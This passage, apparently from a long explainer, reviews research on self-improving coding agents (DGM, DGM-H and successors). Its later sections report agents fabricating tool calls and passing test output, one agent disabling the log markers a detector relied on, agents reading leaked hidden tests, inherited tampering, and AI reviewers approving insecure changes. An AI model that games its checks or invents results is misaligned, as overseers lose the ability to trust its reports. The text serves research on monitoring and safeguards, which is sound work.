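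The modifiers may have learned something fairly basic, however. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as in paper review. A modifier that inspects the test results before editing would soon find this problem, but the starting instruction doesn't include this step. A person could add it in one sentence. The paper includes no control with that sentence added, so it is unclear how much of the 0.62 depends on anything more sophisticated.

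### Memory and tracking

Many of the code changes concerned past results. The modifiers added functions that summarized test results and inserted the summary into the next instruction. One wrote a performance tracker that compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. The tracker has no dedicated field for an agent's parent, so the average may fall simply because the search has moved to a weaker branch of the archive.

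Another modifier created a memory file for its conclusions. Its notes on paper review followed three agents:

| Generation | Accuracy | Share of papers accepted | Conclusion in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | Too harsh |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | Best balance |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | An earlier change over-corrected |

The modifier attributed the last result to phrases such as "critical yet fair", which had made the reviewer too lenient. It replaced these phrases with explicit reasons for rejection and a target of accepting about 40% of papers. The DGM's diagnosis could not make this kind of comparison across attempts. But some of the lessons may have been noise, since a two-point gap between generations 55 and 64 could easily arise by chance if each agent reviewed 100 papers.

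Some modifiers also varied their approach with the number of iterations left. One called for fundamental changes when more than five remained and cautious repairs when two or fewer did.

The researchers credit memory and tracking for the successful transfer to mathematics. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by removing either feature from a transferred modifier and checking whether imp@50 fell. In the EMHO experiments, which used a different setting, removing the history of earlier versions lowered the score.

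### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The search began by picking parents at random. From then on, the newest agent in the archive ran its own version of the selection code, and modifiers could rewrite that code along with everything else. The scores below are averages over paper review and robot reward design, again with five runs per method:

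| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Hand-written DGM-H rule | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The medians suggest that agents can improve on random selection but not on the hand-written rule. The hand-written rule's advantage over random selection is also uncertain, because its worst run scored lower than every random run.

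In all five editable runs, the agents soon wrote a version of a well-known method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to the scores of options the search has rarely tried:

rating = score + c × √( ln(all children + 1) / (agent's children + 1) )

If c is 0.2 and the archive's agents have had 50 children in total, an agent with a score of 0.8 and nine children gets a rating of 0.93. An agent with a score of 0.6 and no children gets 1.00, so it ranks first. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some explored more when progress slowed. The researchers suspect that this growing complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably.

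The poetry problem is another possible explanation. An agent's score measures how well it reviews papers and designs rewards, while its selection code affects only which agents come later. The scores therefore give little evidence of whether the selection code is good, and the next agent to enter the archive may bring a different version from another branch.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *HYPER ALGORITHM DESIGN AGENT*, Yu, Gong and colleagues left parent selection fixed, using a rule borrowed from the DGM and DGM-H. Their self-modifying "hyper agent" rewrote the instructions of a second agent, which designed optimization algorithms. In their pseudocode, the archive stores the algorithms but only one current version of the two agents, so a harmful self-modification could affect every later round.

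### Does the improvement accelerate?

*Hyperagents* presents DGM-H as a possible route to self-accelerating improvement, but the experiments do not establish that improvement accelerates or continues without limit. The researchers report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they name the fixed tasks and the fixed search process as limits on "truly unbounded progress".

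In the longest mathematics runs, starting with a transferred hyperagent saved time but had little effect on the final result. After 200 iterations with self-modification switched on, searches that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, while those that began with the simple starting agent reached 0.610. The difference was not significant. The transferred modifiers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations without changing themselves, so the longer search added almost nothing.

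The search improved a grader that was already strong. When the researchers combined a transferred modifier with ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader, 200 iterations raised its test score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full grading benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The transfer test compares the starting modifier with one later modifier from each run, so it shows that modifiers improved at least once but can't show acceleration. To test for acceleration, researchers could take modifiers from several points in the same run and measure imp@50 for each. If self-improvement were accelerating, the gains from one modifier to the next would grow. Each modifier would need the same amount of compute, because evolved agents can make more model calls per iteration, and a faster rise per iteration might only reflect the extra compute.

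## What happened when an agent could change how it was scored?

In both the DGM and DGM-H, the scoring code sat outside the folder that agents could edit. This protects the code, but not necessarily the information it uses. In a separate DGM experiment, one agent got a perfect score by disabling a record that the scoring code relied on. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking: raising the measured score without solving the underlying problem.

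### Invented test results

The experiment began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model behind the SWE-bench agents. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example from a Django task, it wrote a command for running tests, followed by output in which all six tests passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. It then explained what each test had supposedly checked, gave a reason for their speed, and declared the problem fixed.

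The invented output stayed in the conversation, and Sakana AI notes that the agent then continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could cure this fault. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, on the reasoning that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. The agent's score was its average over the three:

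| What happened on a task | Points |
|---|---|
| The model invented at least one tool call | 0 |
| No invented calls, but some of the model's turns used no tool | 1 |
| No invented calls, and every turn used a tool | 2 |

(The table treats each point as all or nothing, which the paper does not quite spell out.)

To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates a tool call tends to copy the markers too, so the scoring code searched the model's text for them. The agents could not see this scoring code while they modified themselves. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, and the only safeguard was an instruction to leave the markers alone.

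### A partial cure and a perfect score

Agent 96 averaged 1.67 over three tasks, the second-highest score in the run. Its individual scores must have been 2, 2 and 1, so the detector found no invented calls. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to recognize. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text.

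Zhang and colleagues count this as progress without objective hacking, though they say it solved the problem only "to some extent". Deleting a false test result could stop it from misleading the agent later, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing another. The deletion may also remove the text that the detector searches, and the score would then overstate the improvement.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second one changed how the agent recorded its tool calls, which removed the markers the detector looked for. The model then had no markers to copy, so it could keep inventing calls without the detector finding them.

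Sakana AI describes this as sabotage of the detector, but the code doesn't show that the model was aiming at the detector. A comment in the code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, which is an ordinary reason to rewrite a log. If enough agents rewrite their logging code, one of them may break the detector by accident, and it will get the best score.

Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, although they give no figures. Hiding the code didn't prevent the hacking, since agent 114 appeared in a run where the code was hidden.

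A rule rejecting any run in which tools ran but no markers appeared would have caught this agent. Recording tool calls outside the agent would be more robust, because the agent's self-modifications could not affect the record. The DGM paper similarly suggests that future systems include a part that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Why tampering spreads

A child starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits any tampering along with the useful tools. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks but tampers with its score to make it read 60%, the DGM's formula for choosing parents gives it a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.12 before it has children. That makes it six times as likely to be picked. Its children will also appear to score about 60%. A child that removed the tampering would fall back to 30% and rarely be picked as a parent.

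Testing an agent on more tasks tends to lower a score inflated by luck, but repeated testing doesn't correct a score that has been tampered with. HGM pools results across a family, which would worsen the problem because every descendant's false successes would count in the family's favour.

Agent 114 may never have had children, because the DGM's usual rule bars agents with a perfect score from becoming parents. The paper doesn't explain how that rule applied to a scale from 0 to 2. An agent that used the same trick but scored slightly below perfect could have become a parent and passed the trick on.

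### Hidden tests in the diagnosis prompt

The main SWE-bench experiment had a different weakness. o1 saw the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failed task, so in principle it could have included an answer in its request to the agent, and the agent could have written that answer into its scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their manual inspection found no memorized answers, and that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models.

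The inspection is fairly convincing for the best agent because none of its six published code changes contains the answer to a particular issue. Inspection is worse at catching features that look general but happen to suit the test set. For instance, the agent's rule for recognizing test files worked for Django and Sphinx but not for SymPy or Astropy.

The transfer results are weaker evidence against memorization than they look. The tests with other models used the same SWE-bench tasks, and a memorized answer would work whichever model ran the scaffold. Only the transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot helps address this concern, because answers to Django issues don't help with Polyglot exercises. It shows that some of the agent's gains were general, but not how much. Running the best agent on the 300 SWE-bench tasks not used in the experiment would be a more direct check.

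### Answers within an agent's reach

Security researchers Roesner and Kohno (2026) later found a more direct leak in the Polyglot experiments. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, they report that the released code for DGM-H removed the hidden tests and reference solutions from each exercise's folder but left them in the folder's version history. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them there and used them. The original DGM's code had the same flaw. The *Hyperagents* team confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

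Roesner and Kohno note that the older models in the published DGM-H runs may not have exploited the leak. Searching the released logs for commands that read the version history would help settle this. Several successors adapted the DGM's code and ran it with stronger models. If they set up the exercises in the same way, their high Polyglot scores need the same check.

Unlike agent 114, an agent that looks up the answers leaves the scoring code and its records intact. Its score is accurate, because the solution did pass, but the score no longer measures the agent's ability to write a passing solution.

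### What the safeguards can catch

The DGM and DGM-H experiments used several safeguards, which deal with different risks:

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with restricted network access | Damage to the host computer | A false record or a leaked answer inside the sandbox |
| Time limits | Endless loops and runaway use of resources | A harmful change that runs quickly |
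| Archive of code changes | Nothing by itself, but it lets people trace a change and return to an earlier agent | Any problem that nobody looks for |
| Human review | Tampering that is visible in the code or logs | Subtle changes, or a few bad ones among hundreds |
| Test tasks kept out of the search (DGM-H) | Gains that exist only on the training tasks | Tampering that also affects the final test |

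The sandbox and time limits did not stop agent 114, because its change did not harm the computer. People caught the change by reading the code, which Sakana AI says the archive made easy. It also helped that the agent's perfect score attracted attention and that there were only two modifications to read. Sakana AI says more work is needed to prevent such tampering.

Review gets harder as searches grow. The main DGM-H experiment alone had five runs of 100 iterations each, or about 500 rewrites. *Hyperagents* warns that self-improving systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. It also acknowledges that withholding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score.

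### An audit of the released runs

An AI model can read every change, and at little cost. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to examine the released runs of several systems, including these two:

| Result | DGM | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations with at least one finding | 63.1% | 73.6% |
| Average findings per iteration | 1.18 | 0.94 |
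| Average findings carried by the final best agent | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Most common location | Recording (30%) | Evaluation (59%) |

Some findings entered a lineage within the first ten iterations and were still there in the final agent, 80 to 100 iterations later. This fits the argument that children inherit their parents' faults and that selection by score doesn't remove them.

The percentages are based on Wang and colleagues' very broad definition of tampering. It includes any change that makes a record inaccurate, leaves out something required or breaks a procedure, whatever the model intended and whether or not the score rose. Agent 6's editor, which reported success when it had changed nothing, would probably count, even though that fault almost certainly lowered the agent's score.

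The auditor also makes mistakes. In a trial with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. One iteration can contain many edits. If it contained ten harmless ones, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, though, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote each planted harmless edit as a close counterpart to a bad one.

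The audit is good evidence that agents often change how results are recorded or judged, but much weaker evidence that their benchmark scores were false. In the main coding experiments, hidden tests decided whether a solution was correct, so an agent could not raise its score just by rewriting its own logs.

The method looks useful for screening. At the prices in the study, Luna cost less than half a cent per change, so checking all 80 rewrites in a DGM run would cost about 35 cents. People could then concentrate on the changes it flagged, though it misses about a quarter of the planted ones.

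### When the tasks reward the wrong thing

Even if no agent can alter its score, a search will favour agents that behave badly when the tasks reward bad behaviour. Roesner and Kohno tested this by giving three systems tasks that agents could pass only by adopting an insecure programming habit. Two of them, SICA and DGM-H, produced agents that repeated the habit on ordinary tasks, where it was unnecessary and unsafe.

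The DGM did so only after the researchers rewrote its diagnosis prompt. The original prompt ruled out project-specific improvements, which steered the agents away from building the habit into their tools. Roesner and Kohno believe this protection was accidental, since nobody wrote the prompt with security in mind.

The habit was also hard to remove. It persisted through further evolution on harmless tasks, and even on a general security benchmark. Only tasks designed to penalize it had a clear effect, and even then, traces of it remained in the agent's code in two of the three systems. An archive like the DGM's would help here only if someone knew which ancestor did not yet have the habit.

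Review by other AI models gave limited protection. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers approved the harmful changes. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto security problems. It approved the first harmful change it reviewed, partly because the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but objected to the next.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses the weaknesses of a fixed score by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator can replace the current one only if it passes a check against ground truth that does not depend on any evaluator. This could help a search stop using a test that agents have learned to exploit, as long as the agents cannot alter the ground truth or the record of how each evaluator performed on it.
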